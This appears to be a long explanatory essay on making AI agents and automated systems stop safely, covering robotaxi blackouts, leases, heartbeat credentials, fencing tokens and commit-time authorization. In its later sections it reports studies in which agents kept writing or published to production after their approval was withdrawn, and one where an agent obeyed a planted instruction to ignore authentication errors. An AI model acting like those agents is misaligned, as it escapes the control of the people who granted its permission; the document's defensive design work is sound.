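On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets. These cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. The assistant gives advice but does not steer, and the car waits for the reply.

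Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the blackout also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the resulting backlog delayed replies. The waiting cars added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), some signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended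 when the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to move the others. The 1,593 stops include some in ordinary traffic jams, so the figure does not show how many the backlog caused.

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cancelling new trips had not cleared the streets, because each car still had to drive somewhere.

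Waymo's chief executive texted the mayor that evening that cars were pulling over or heading back to base, and that "given congestion pull over may be best at times", as quoted in Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The depot was the better place to stop, but the roads to it were congested.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. He said the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have trouble. Waymo's timeline partly supports his view, since 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. The company said it did not immediately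 cancel trips because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

Staffing was part of the problem, since the same report counts about 70 remote assistants, or one for every 12 cars that entered the blackout area if all the assistants had been available. But the cars needed so many answers because Waymo had kept a confirmation rule in their software that it wrote, out of caution, when its fleet was young. Waiting for an answer was cautious for one car at one junction, but hundreds of cars following the same rule helped to block a city. Koopman is right that managers should have noticed this, but they could also have corrected it in the code.

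Another difficulty, which Smith raised in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, is that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the software handles each car as a separate case.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out. Its product director told a city hearing that cars in such a region need not ask for help at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first, but declined to say how many remote operators it has per car. Marking a region should prevent the same backlog in another blackout, but in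 an earthquake the cars would need help with different problems and would again have to wait for people to respond.

A mass stop in Wuhan three months later seems to have had a different cause. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on busy roads on 31 March 2026, and that police blamed a "system failure". 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese press article, attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Other drivers rear-ended some of the cars, and passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. If that unofficial account is right, the fallback worked as designed in every car, but stopping on the spot was the wrong response on a ring road.

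Waymo has since begun to pause service earlier, which leaves fewer cars on the road that might have to find a place to stop. When heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo had reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo paused all service in the city from 4 a.m. the following Monday, ahead of more storms.

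### When pulling over does the harm

A rule that a car should always clear the road would also be unsafe, as a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator, its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

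Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would stay put after a similar crash. The permit authorities also acted, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

The roadside is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but to get there, a system that has just had an accident must drive for several more seconds. The manoeuvre was safe only if nobody was under or against the car, and the software had not established that. Each action in a minimal risk manoeuvre can do harm if the system has misidentified the reason for stopping.

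An agent that cleans up when it stops runs the same risk. In the supplier job, a closing routine that restored the old bank details could put back a fraudster's accounts.

### A ranked list of stop states

These cases suggest that designers should write a ranked list of stop states, specifying what each one requires and how long it can last. The system should choose the highest-ranked state whose requirements it can confirm at that moment. Designers should then check what happens if every unit makes the same choice at once.

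Many agents don't need such a list. If an agent that summarises reports halts halfway, somebody reads the reports instead. The list is worth writing when others depend on the agent's work continuing. Suppose the company with 300 suppliers later gives an agent the daily payment run, in which it matches invoices to deliveries and decides what to pay. The list might look like this:

| Stop state, best first | What it requires | How long it can last |
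|---|---|---|
| A simple program pays invoices that a person has already approved, to accounts with no recent changes | Approvals and bank records that nobody has reason to doubt | A few days, until the approved invoices run out |
| The program pays only urgent invoices that a named clerk confirms by telephone | A clerk who answers | One day at a time |
| The payment system holds all supplier payments and tells the accounts department | A payment system that still enforces holds | Until the first invoice falls due |
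| The bank blocks every payment from the account | Only the bank | Hours, because wages leave from the same account |

The first state is fail-operational in a limited way, like a car in limp-home mode. Suppliers still get paid, but nobody makes new decisions about whom to pay. The last state depends on the fewest things working properly but does the most damage to the business, so it suits cases where someone has taken control of the payment system.

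A small program outside the agent should choose the state, using facts it can check. If it cannot confirm that the bank records are sound, it should not use the first state, even if the others are inconvenient. It can move down the list on its own as conditions worsen, but a person should approve any move back up, much as ISO keeps a car from resuming normal driving on its own. The order can also change with the date, because holding all supplier payments does little harm on a quiet Monday but a lot on the last working day before a holiday.

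The check for many units matters because agents often share a supplier. If the company has 40 subsidiaries, each with a payment agent that uses the same language model from the same provider, one outage at the provider stops all 40. If they all go to the second state, the same few clerks receive 40 requests for confirmation, and a backlog forms as it did in San Francisco. Adding clerks helps only up to a point, so the company also needs a way to tell every payment program that there is a general outage. Programs with sound records could then use the first state without asking anyone. When the provider recovers, the agents should restart in groups so that they don't all send their delayed requests at once. Waymo similarly returned its cars to their depots in waves.

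Holds by several agents can also add up to harm that can't be seen from any one agent's list. A haulage firm may be able to wait a week for money from one subsidiary, but if all 40 subsidiaries are its customers and all hold their payments, it may be unable to pay its drivers. The maximum time for the third state must therefore be based on how long a supplier can wait when every subsidiary stops paying, which is probably much shorter than the limit any one subsidiary would set alone.

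In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Koopman said Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. A company with 40 payment agents can run such a drill more cheaply than a robotaxi firm. It can switch them all off on a quiet afternoon, count the questions that reach the clerks, and see which suppliers would have gone unpaid.

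## How can permission to act expire by itself?

A stop state is of little use if the agent keeps working, and an order to stop may never reach it. The program that sends the order may have crashed, the network may be down, or the person in charge may not know that anything is wrong. Designers can avoid relying on the order by making permission depend on a repeated signal and end when the signal stops. The automatic air brake does this with pressure in a pipe. An agent's permission can work the same way if somebody has to keep renewing it.

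### Machines that act on silence

A train's dead-man control applies the brakes when the driver lets go of a pedal or handle. Similarly, a computer's *watchdog timer* counts down separately from the main program and restarts the computer if it reaches zero. The program normally keeps resetting the timer, but it stops doing so if it gets caught in an endless loop. On a space probe, a *command-loss timer* measures the time since the last command from Earth, often with a limit of several days. If the time runs out, the probe tries its spare equipment in case its own radio is at fault.

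An agent's permission should work like the system on the train, where the signal comes from the person who is supposed to be in charge. A watchdog gets its signal from the program it monitors, so resetting its timer shows only that the program is running. If the signal stops, the watchdog restarts the program, which suits a frozen controller but not an agent that somebody has stopped trusting.

### How a lease works

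Cary Gray and David Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, worked out the timing of such permissions, or leases, for computers that share files. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file, but the copy becomes out of date when somebody changes the original. The server therefore grants the workstation a lease of, say, 10 seconds when it fetches the file. During that time the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server, and nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. After 10 seconds the workstation has to renew the lease, and it gets a fresh copy if the file has changed. If the workstation has crashed and somebody else wants to change the file, the server can make the change once the lease runs out, without finding out what happened to the workstation.

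A server that crashes may lose its record of the leases it granted. The simplest remedy is to store only the longest term it ever granted and delay all changes for that long after it restarts. The same rule helps a monitor that has lost contact with the supplier agent and can't tell whether the agent has crashed or is just slow. If the monitor waits for the length of the longest possible lease before it starts a replacement at record 181, the two agents will not both have permission to change records.

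The holder can never use the whole term, because some of it passes while the lease is on its way and the clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton give the usable term as:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2 × m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the lease's term on the server, t_c is the term the holder can use, m_prop is the time a message takes to travel, m_proc is the time a computer takes to send or receive one, and ε is an allowance for clock error. If the lease lasts 10 seconds, the message takes 0.2 seconds in total, including processing, and the allowance is 0.5 seconds, the holder can rely on the lease for 9.3 seconds. With the same message time and allowance, a 0.6-second lease gives the holder no usable time, but anyone who wants to change the file still has to wait.

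Clock errors are dangerous in only one direction. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may treat the lease as over while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors make the holder give up the lease early, which adds a few messages. The clocks don't have to show the same time if their drift has a known limit, because the server can send the lease as a duration.

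Gray and Cheriton's scheme relies on the lease holder to check its own clock. An agent should not be relied on for this, so the database that receives its requests should check each one against the database's own clock. If that clock runs slow, the agent's permission will last too long. Even with this check, a request that the database accepted in time may take effect after the lease has ended.

Short leases limit the delay after a failure, while long ones need fewer renewals. Gray and Cheriton estimated this trade-off from a record of one workstation recompiling a program. A 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies correct to 10% of its level without leases, and brought the server's total load to within 5% of its level with permanent leases. On a network where a message and its reply took 100 milliseconds, responses were 10.1% slower with 10-second leases than with permanent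 ones, and 3.6% slower with 30-second leases. So most of the reduction in load comes from the first few seconds of a lease's term. The 10-second figure has no special meaning for agents, whose designers have to weigh the burden of renewals against the harm an unsupervised agent could do before its lease ends.

### How much can an agent do on one lease?

Suppose the supplier agent has a 10-minute lease that a control program renews every 5 minutes. If the control program fails, the agent has between 5 and 10 minutes left, depending on how long ago the last renewal was. At one write every 2 seconds, it can make 150 to 300 more writes. The whole job is 300 writes, so the agent could finish it before the lease expires.

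With a term *T* and a renewal interval *r*, permission lasts for between *T* − *r* and *T* after the controller is lost. If a renewal fails, there is also *T* − *r* to repair it before the agent stops needlessly. With a 10-minute term, renewing every minute instead of every 5 minutes would raise the repair time from 5 minutes to 9. Harmless faults would stop the job less often, but the agent would keep its permission for at least 9 minutes after a real loss of control. Only a shorter term lowers the maximum. The lease matters most when nobody can reach the database, since a person who can reach it can revoke the agent's credentials at once.

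The number of writes also grows with the agent's speed. An agent that worked ten times as fast could make 3,000 writes in the same 10 minutes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) therefore proposes counting actions instead of minutes. (Parakhin works at Okta, which sells identity-management software.) Each credential carries a budget of *n* actions. When the agent has used them up, it has to ask a central authority for more, and the authority refuses if somebody has revoked the permission. An agent that has used *k* actions when its permission is revoked can take at most *n* − *k* more, however fast it works. Under a time limit, the maximum number is the agent's speed multiplied by the length of the term.

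Parakhin tested this in a simulation. An agent making 100 requests per time step made 6,000 unauthorised requests under a 60-step lease, and 50 under a budget of 50. Sending the revocation directly to the agent took 5 steps and let 500 requests through. These results follow arithmetically from the settings, so they don't show how deployed agents behave. In a banking scenario with slower agents, the budget gave no advantage, averaging 32.3 unauthorised actions against 29.9 under a lease. The paper's largest improvement, a factor of 184, came from a scenario with a misbehaving agent. But the lease there lasted 3,000 steps and the simulation only 300, so the lease could not expire during the run.

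Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about 10 operations a second should not hold permissions limited by time. Speed alone seems the wrong test, because the supplier agent is 20 times slower and could still finish the whole job on one lease. A better test is how many actions an agent can take before its permission expires, and how much harm those actions could do.

Smaller budgets require more frequent renewals. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% with a budget of 50 actions and 10% with a budget of 10. Parakhin also acknowledges that a budget limits the number of actions but not their severity. An attacker who controls the agent could use all 50 actions on the largest suppliers. If an agent hands work to ten helpers, each with its own budget of 50, the helpers can take 500 actions in total.

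A budget alone also doesn't expire while the agent is idle. An agent that pauses with 20 writes left could make them a month later, after everyone has forgotten about the job. The supplier database could instead allow 20 writes or 10 minutes, whichever runs out first. The database should keep the count itself, because an agent that loses its memory in a crash would also lose the count.

### Heartbeats for groups of agents

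Many agents start other agents and give them their own credentials, so stopping the parent leaves its sub-agents running. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns more generally that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. Shorter-lived credentials help, but somebody then has to renew hundreds of them, and renewal usually requires a connection to a central server.

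Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, removes the need for that connection. Every 10 seconds, the parent agent signs a short message called a heartbeat, which contains the number of the current 10-second interval, and sends it to its sub-agents. Each sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to every request and signs the request with its own key. The receiving system checks the signatures and rejects the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. For this it needs only its own clock and the parent's public key (the code for checking the parent's signatures), which it stored earlier. When the parent stops, the heartbeats stop, and every sub-agent loses its permission within

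30 s + 10 s + clock error

even if the network has split and no message about the shutdown can get through.

With these settings, permission lasted at most 39.2 seconds in Deochake's tests. That maximum rose to 70 seconds when the receiving system's clock ran 30 seconds slow. A fast clock caused needless refusals.

Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, also ran five agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and killed the parent program while they were calling tools. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access, the agents had tokens valid for an hour and made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake recorded. With heartbeats and a 20-second limit, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The paper's chart shows zero calls for the heartbeat version because it counts only those made after the permission ran out. Both groups made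 about four calls a second, so the heartbeats shortened the agents' permission without slowing them down. At that rate, agents with one-hour tokens could have made about 14,000 calls in the full hour.

In another test, an agent received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep calling tools. With only filters around the model as protection, the agent made 20 successful calls after its permission should have ended. With heartbeats, the model still obeyed the planted instruction, but the receiving system refused all 10 of its attempts. This is a good reason to enforce expiry outside the agent. The checks added only 0.71% to the time the agents took over five sample tasks.

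The scheme works only after somebody has noticed the problem and stopped the parent. Until then, a parent that has gone wrong keeps producing heartbeats. A thief who has copied its signing key can also produce them.

### Permission that ends when the job changes

A permission may also need to end because the agent or its task is no longer what somebody approved. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with permission to investigate a failed test. If the agent later adds a tool that uses the network, or moves from testing a program to releasing it, the old permission may allow actions the user never considered.

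Their lease has five parts: a goal, a phase of the task, the resources the agent may touch, the types of effect it may cause, and a budget of protected actions. They chose a budget over a deadline to keep the mathematics simple, but say a working system could have both. The user's grant also lists the kinds of change that do not suspend it. If any other change occurs, a monitor outside the agent suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is within the grant's limits.

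Zhang and Zhang also let an agent earn wider permissions, up to a limit the user has fixed. They observe that permissions tend to rise to this limit and stay there, because evidence of good work accumulates and nothing forces a reduction. They therefore add another kind of expiry, in which the agent loses any permission it has not used within a set number of steps. The work is all theoretical, and they have not yet measured how often such changes happen or how many useful jobs the monitor would interrupt.

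Dividing the supplier job into phases would be useful on its own. A lease for entering bank details would cover only writes to the 300 records. Releasing the hold on payments belongs to a later phase, so it would need a new lease, which the accounts department would grant after checking the records. The agent could not use its old lease to start the payments, however long that lease lasted.

### What must not expire

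When a file lease runs out, the workstation loses the right to use its copy, and the server goes ahead with any change that somebody else was waiting to make. This is reasonable for files, because a crashed workstation should not hold up other people for ever.

Like a file lease, the hold on payments makes other people wait while the agent works. If it also expires like one, the payments go out. Suppose the agent's permission and its hold both last 10 minutes, and the agent crashes after changing 180 records. Once both expire, the agent can no longer change anything, as intended, but the payment system is also free to pay suppliers from half-changed records. A team could easily build this by accident, for example by following Candea and Fox's rule that components should hold resources only on leases and treating the hold as one of those resources.

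For each time limit, the team should therefore work out what happens if nobody comes back. The agent's permission should end, because an agent without permission does no further damage, but the hold should stay, because a late payment is easier to put right than a payment to a fraudster. Only a person in the accounts department should be able to lift the hold.

Because invoices fall due, the hold can still have a timer, but the timer should alert someone well before the last safe date and leave the payments stopped. If the hold expired by itself, the danger would be a fast clock ending it too early, whereas the danger with an agent's permission is a slow clock extending it.

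The agent's permissions don't all need to expire at the same time. The team might let the right to change records expire a little before the right to write to the log, so that the agent has time to record where it stopped.

### Renewals that fail, and renewals that never fail

When permission expires by itself, a job may stop even though nothing is wrong with it. Deochake simulated 100 agents on a network that lost 10% of heartbeats, a very high rate inside a data centre. Receiving systems wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11% when the limit was 10 seconds. With the 30-second limit, an agent that already has a recent heartbeat must miss four in a row before its requests fail, which should happen only 0.01% of the time. The rest of the 0.15% probably comes from the start of each run, when an agent that misses its first heartbeat has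 no older one to use. If so, sending a heartbeat with the original credential would prevent most of these refusals.

Sending several heartbeats in advance also made refusals rarer, but an agent can go on using the extra ones after a shutdown.

These figures assume that messages go missing independently. If the program that sends the renewals crashes, every agent that depends on it stops at about the same time. At the company with 40 subsidiaries, all 40 payment agents would stop, and one accounts department would have to deal with them. People can also fail to send messages. In April 1978, controllers went a week without sending a command to the Voyager 2 probe, and its command-loss timer switched it to a spare receiver that turned out to be faulty.

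Renewals that never fail are harder to notice and probably more dangerous. On 31 January 2003, a train driver had a heart attack at the controls near Waterfall, New South Wales, Australia. The inquiry found, according to Research Data Australia, that the weight of his legs held the dead-man pedal in position, so the emergency brake never came on. The train derailed on a curve, and seven people died. The pedal worked as built, but pressure on it no longer showed that anyone was driving. Some European railways use a pedal that the driver must also release briefly about every 30 seconds, which the weight of a leg cannot do.

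The same mistake is easy to make in software. An engineer tired of interrupted jobs can write a small program that renews every lease on time, and no lease will expire while that program runs. Gray and Cheriton similarly pointed out in 1989 that a workstation renewing its leases in advance would keep doing so while idle. Deochake's heartbeats also have this weakness. They come from the parent agent's software, so they show that the parent is running but not that a person is watching it.

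One remedy is to limit renewals. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a design in which agents get five-minute tokens that they can renew only a set number of times. With a limit of 11 renewals, a job could run for about an hour before somebody had to approve it again.

That approval must also reflect a real decision. A clerk who has to press a button every five minutes will soon press it out of habit. If the agent supplies the reason for its own renewal, such as a report that all is well, a faulty or hijacked agent can supply it too. Zhang and Zhang prove a version of this for permissions that an agent earns. When the agent can produce all the required evidence itself, the evidence gives no protection against an attacker beyond the ceiling that the user fixed at the start. Holding an attacker below that ceiling requires something the agent cannot produce, such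 as a person's signature.

It therefore makes sense to use two leases of different lengths. A monitoring program could renew the short one every few seconds, after checking that each new account number matches the source list. The longer one might last an hour. To renew it, a clerk would have to phone one of the suppliers whose record had changed since the last renewal, using a number already on file, and enter the last four digits of the account number the supplier gave. If the clerk has gone home, the longer lease expires and the job stops with the hold still in place.

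## Why can work continue after permission has expired?

Suppose the program that runs the supplier agent checks its lease before every write. It finds four seconds left and prepares the new account number for supplier 181. The operating system then suspends the program for two minutes. The lease runs out and a replacement agent takes over the job. Supplier 181 rings to correct the number, and the replacement enters the correction. When the old program resumes where it stopped, it has already passed the lease check, so it sends its write and overwrites the correction with the wrong number.

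A program can pause while it holds a lease, then resume and write data without noticing that the lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016) described this fault in an essay on locks shared by several computers, and noted that HBase, a widely used database, once had it. Checking the lease again just before the write does not fix the fault, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Such pauses are common because some programming languages stop a program while they reclaim memory, occasionally for minutes, and a program may also have to wait for a slow disk or a busy processor.

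A network delay can also make a request arrive late, even if the program sent it on time. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network held data packets for about 90 seconds, so a program's lease could have expired between sending a write and the write's arrival.

A database that checks leases against its own clock will refuse many requests made under expired leases, but Kleppmann points out that a computer's clock can jump by minutes when an administrator or a time server corrects it.

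### Refusing old permission by number

Fencing identifies outdated writes by a number instead of by time. Each time the lock service grants a lease, it issues a token one higher than the last, and the holder attaches that token to every write. In Kleppmann's example, one client receives token 33 and then stalls until its lease expires. Another client receives token 34 and writes. The storage server records token 34, so when the first client resumes and sends its write with token 33, the server rejects it, however long the delay was.

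The receiving system has to reject the late write, because the stalled client cannot detect that its permission has expired. The open-source data store etcd, which programs often use for locks, includes a small demonstration of a late write and of storage that rejects it.

Google built the same idea into its lock service, Chubby, which Burrows (2006) describes in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*. According to Whittaker's notes on the paper, a lock holder can request a *sequencer*, a string containing the lock's name, mode and generation number. The holder passes the sequencer to a server, such as a file server, which can check with Chubby whether it is still valid. Chubby also has a cruder fallback, which prevents anyone from taking the lock until a set delay has passed since its last release. This protects only against requests that arrive within the delay,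 so a one-minute delay would not have covered the 90 seconds at GitHub.

A database that only compares each token with the highest it has seen will keep accepting writes with token 33 until it receives one with token 34. This gap matters more when an agent is stopped than when it crashes. After a crash, the replacement soon sends a write with token 34. When people stop an agent because they no longer trust it, there may be no replacement, and a delayed write with token 33 would still succeed an hour later. The stop procedure therefore has to take token 34 and register it with the database, even though it has nothing to write.

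The numbers must always increase, which is hard to guarantee. Redlock, the locking algorithm for the Redis data store that Kleppmann was criticising, gives each holder a random value, which shows that two holders differ but not which came later. A counter on one machine is lost if that machine fails, and counters on several machines go out of sync unless the machines run a protocol to agree on each number. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann stood by his conclusions. He doesn't think every lock needs fencing, though. A simple lock will do if it only saves duplicated effort and a failure may mean that a customer gets the same e-mail twice, but a lock that protects bank details needs fencing.

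### The DynamoDB outage

On the night of 19 October 2025, a delayed software worker applied an outdated plan and took down DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Much of Amazon's cloud business depends on this database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence in detail.

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. A component called the Planner regularly produced plans listing the addresses for each name. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, applied the plans. Before starting, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then worked through the list of names.

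That night, one Enactor met unusual delays and had to keep retrying while the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor applied one of these to every name and began deleting much older plans. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when made but was now badly out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was back in use, and this removed every address for the name. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

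DynamoDB connections failed from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m., and the effects on other services lasted into the following afternoon.

Each Enactor replaced a plan in a transaction, so no name ever had a mix of two plans, but the transaction evidently didn't check which plan was newer. AWS's plans came in generations, which could have served as fencing tokens. If the transaction had rejected any plan older than the one in place, the delayed Enactor's update to that name would have failed harmlessly. AWS switched the automation off worldwide and promised to fix the fault before turning it back on, but didn't describe the fix.

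The outage also shows leases lapsing in a sensible way. AWS's management software holds a lease on each physical server and could not renew these leases without DynamoDB. As the leases timed out, customers' programs already running on those servers continued, and only new launches and other changes had to wait. Re-establishing the leases was harder because there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing. The software did not recover them all until 5:28 a.m., about three hours after DynamoDB was back.

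### Does the approval still cover this change?

A fencing token shows which run may write, but not whether anybody approved what the run is writing. If a clerk approves a new account number for supplier 181 and withdraws the approval ten minutes later, the agent's token is still the latest one, so the database will accept the write.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization* to deal with this. The system that makes a change permanent must have a complete and current justification for that exact change at the moment it makes it. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

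| Evidence | What it has to establish | For supplier 181 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers the change | The clerk has not withdrawn the approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | Nobody has altered the record since the clerk looked at it |
| Dependency | Whatever had to come first has finished | A colleague has confirmed the number with the supplier by telephone |
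| Binding | The request matches what was approved | It has the same supplier, operation and account number |
| Eligibility | This run may still act | Nobody has cancelled the run or replaced it |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three requirements are optional, because some changes do not depend on anything else. Fencing tokens supply only eligibility.

All the evidence for a change has to belong to one justification, as Santos-Grueiro shows with the example of a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. A system that checks each kind of evidence separately finds a live grant in approval 3 and a premise that matches the current ticket in the one that came with approval 4. Both are genuine and current, so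 the system allows the change, even though the only live approval was given for version 7.

The faulty check requires every kind of evidence to be present but lets different justifications supply different kinds. The correct check requires at least one justification to supply them all. Any case that passes the correct check also passes the faulty one, but the reverse isn't true. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to label each piece of evidence with the justification it was issued for and to reject combinations drawn from different justifications. One complete justification is still enough. If two clerks independently approve the same change and one withdraws, the other's approval still covers it. Santos-Grueiro built the mixed cases for testing and reports none from a deployed product, so how often they occur is unknown.

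The service must check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, a program can pause between the two and make the change after its approval has expired. In tests on three small services, rechecking just before the write let through all three changes whose approval expired right after the recheck. Combining the check and the write blocked all three.

A system can easily check an approval and change a record in one step if one database holds both. Often they belong to different systems, which makes a single step impossible. The approval system then issues a reservation for the exact change, which works once and soon expires, and the database uses it up as it makes the change. The reservation is a short lease that can remain valid after the approval has ended. If it lasts for τ and each system's clock is within ε of a common time, the change can happen up to τ + 2ε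 after the reservation was issued. With a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, a clerk who withdraws an approval may have to wait 11 seconds before the withdrawal is certain to prevent the change. Very short reservations tend to expire unused. On a desktop computer with 16 workers changing separate records, almost none of the changes finished within 100 milliseconds, while over 98% finished within one second.

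Designers also have to choose premises carefully. In one of Santos-Grueiro's test cases, all five models tested sent two writes together, both approved at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had approval when it ran. If the supplier database kept one version number for the whole table, the write for supplier 1 would invalidate the approvals for the other 299, so each record needs its own number. In a related test, checks tied to the facts behind each change accepted nine harmless changes that a service-wide counter refused.

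To show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for faults, since fixed, in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that a user had approved, although somebody had since rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed. The approval had never covered what the product did, so no lease, however short, would have prevented the fault. Cursor, for instance, showed users a command but hid its arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are across products.

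### What models do when an approval is withdrawn

A simpler safeguard would be to tell the agent that its approval has gone and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that made lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions it was given under still held. Partway through each task, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. In one arrangement the agent received no signal, in another it received a notice with the result of its preparation step, and in the third it had an optional status tool. Each task ran with two different changes, giving 36 runs per model in each arrangement. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

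| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests.

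The "no signal" column makes the models look worse than it should, because when the experimenter silently withdrew an approval, the agent had no way to find out and any completion was necessarily unauthorised. The fairer test is the 14 runs per model in which the agent's ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of these without authority, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 9, and Gemma completed 13.

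Notices worked very well for the three stronger models. The status tool helped only if the model used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12. Qwen failed 15 times with notices, but in 12 of those failures it sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. A more obedient model would have the same problem whenever the approval ended after it last checked. The tasks were synthetic and each ran only once per arrangement, so the exact rates are not very reliable.

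Santos-Grueiro also tested agents on a longer job in OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. They had to fix an old bug in a Python library, test the fix and publish it. After the agent had read its permission to publish to production, the experimenter withdrew that permission without telling it. In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models, the release service checked only whether the code was in the expected state. All 12 runs published to production without permission, and all the published code passed its tests. In another 12 runs, the service also checked the approval at the time of publishing, and none reached production. In 11 of these, the agent published to a staging area instead, under a separate approval that its instructions had named as the fallback. In the other, it stopped. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when permission wasn't withdrawn,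 so their results show little about withdrawal.

Task scores do not show whether an agent kept making changes after its permission was withdrawn. On three retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, four of the models did so in all 12 of their runs. The official scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only the final database.

### Can anything still arrive?

A check at each write deals with one request at a time. Before the accounts department relies on its list of 180 new records and 120 old ones, it also wants to know that no more requests are on the way.

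Suppose the supplier agent, before it stopped, asked a remote scheduling service to release the payment hold at six o'clock. Somebody then cancels the agent's task and receives a confirmation, revokes its access token, and sees that its process has exited. The hold is still released at six, because the scheduling service had already accepted the job and does not need the agent's token to carry it out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar case to show that a cancellation receipt, a revoked token and an ended process, even together, do not establish that all the work has stopped, because none of them accounts for work that another system has already accepted.

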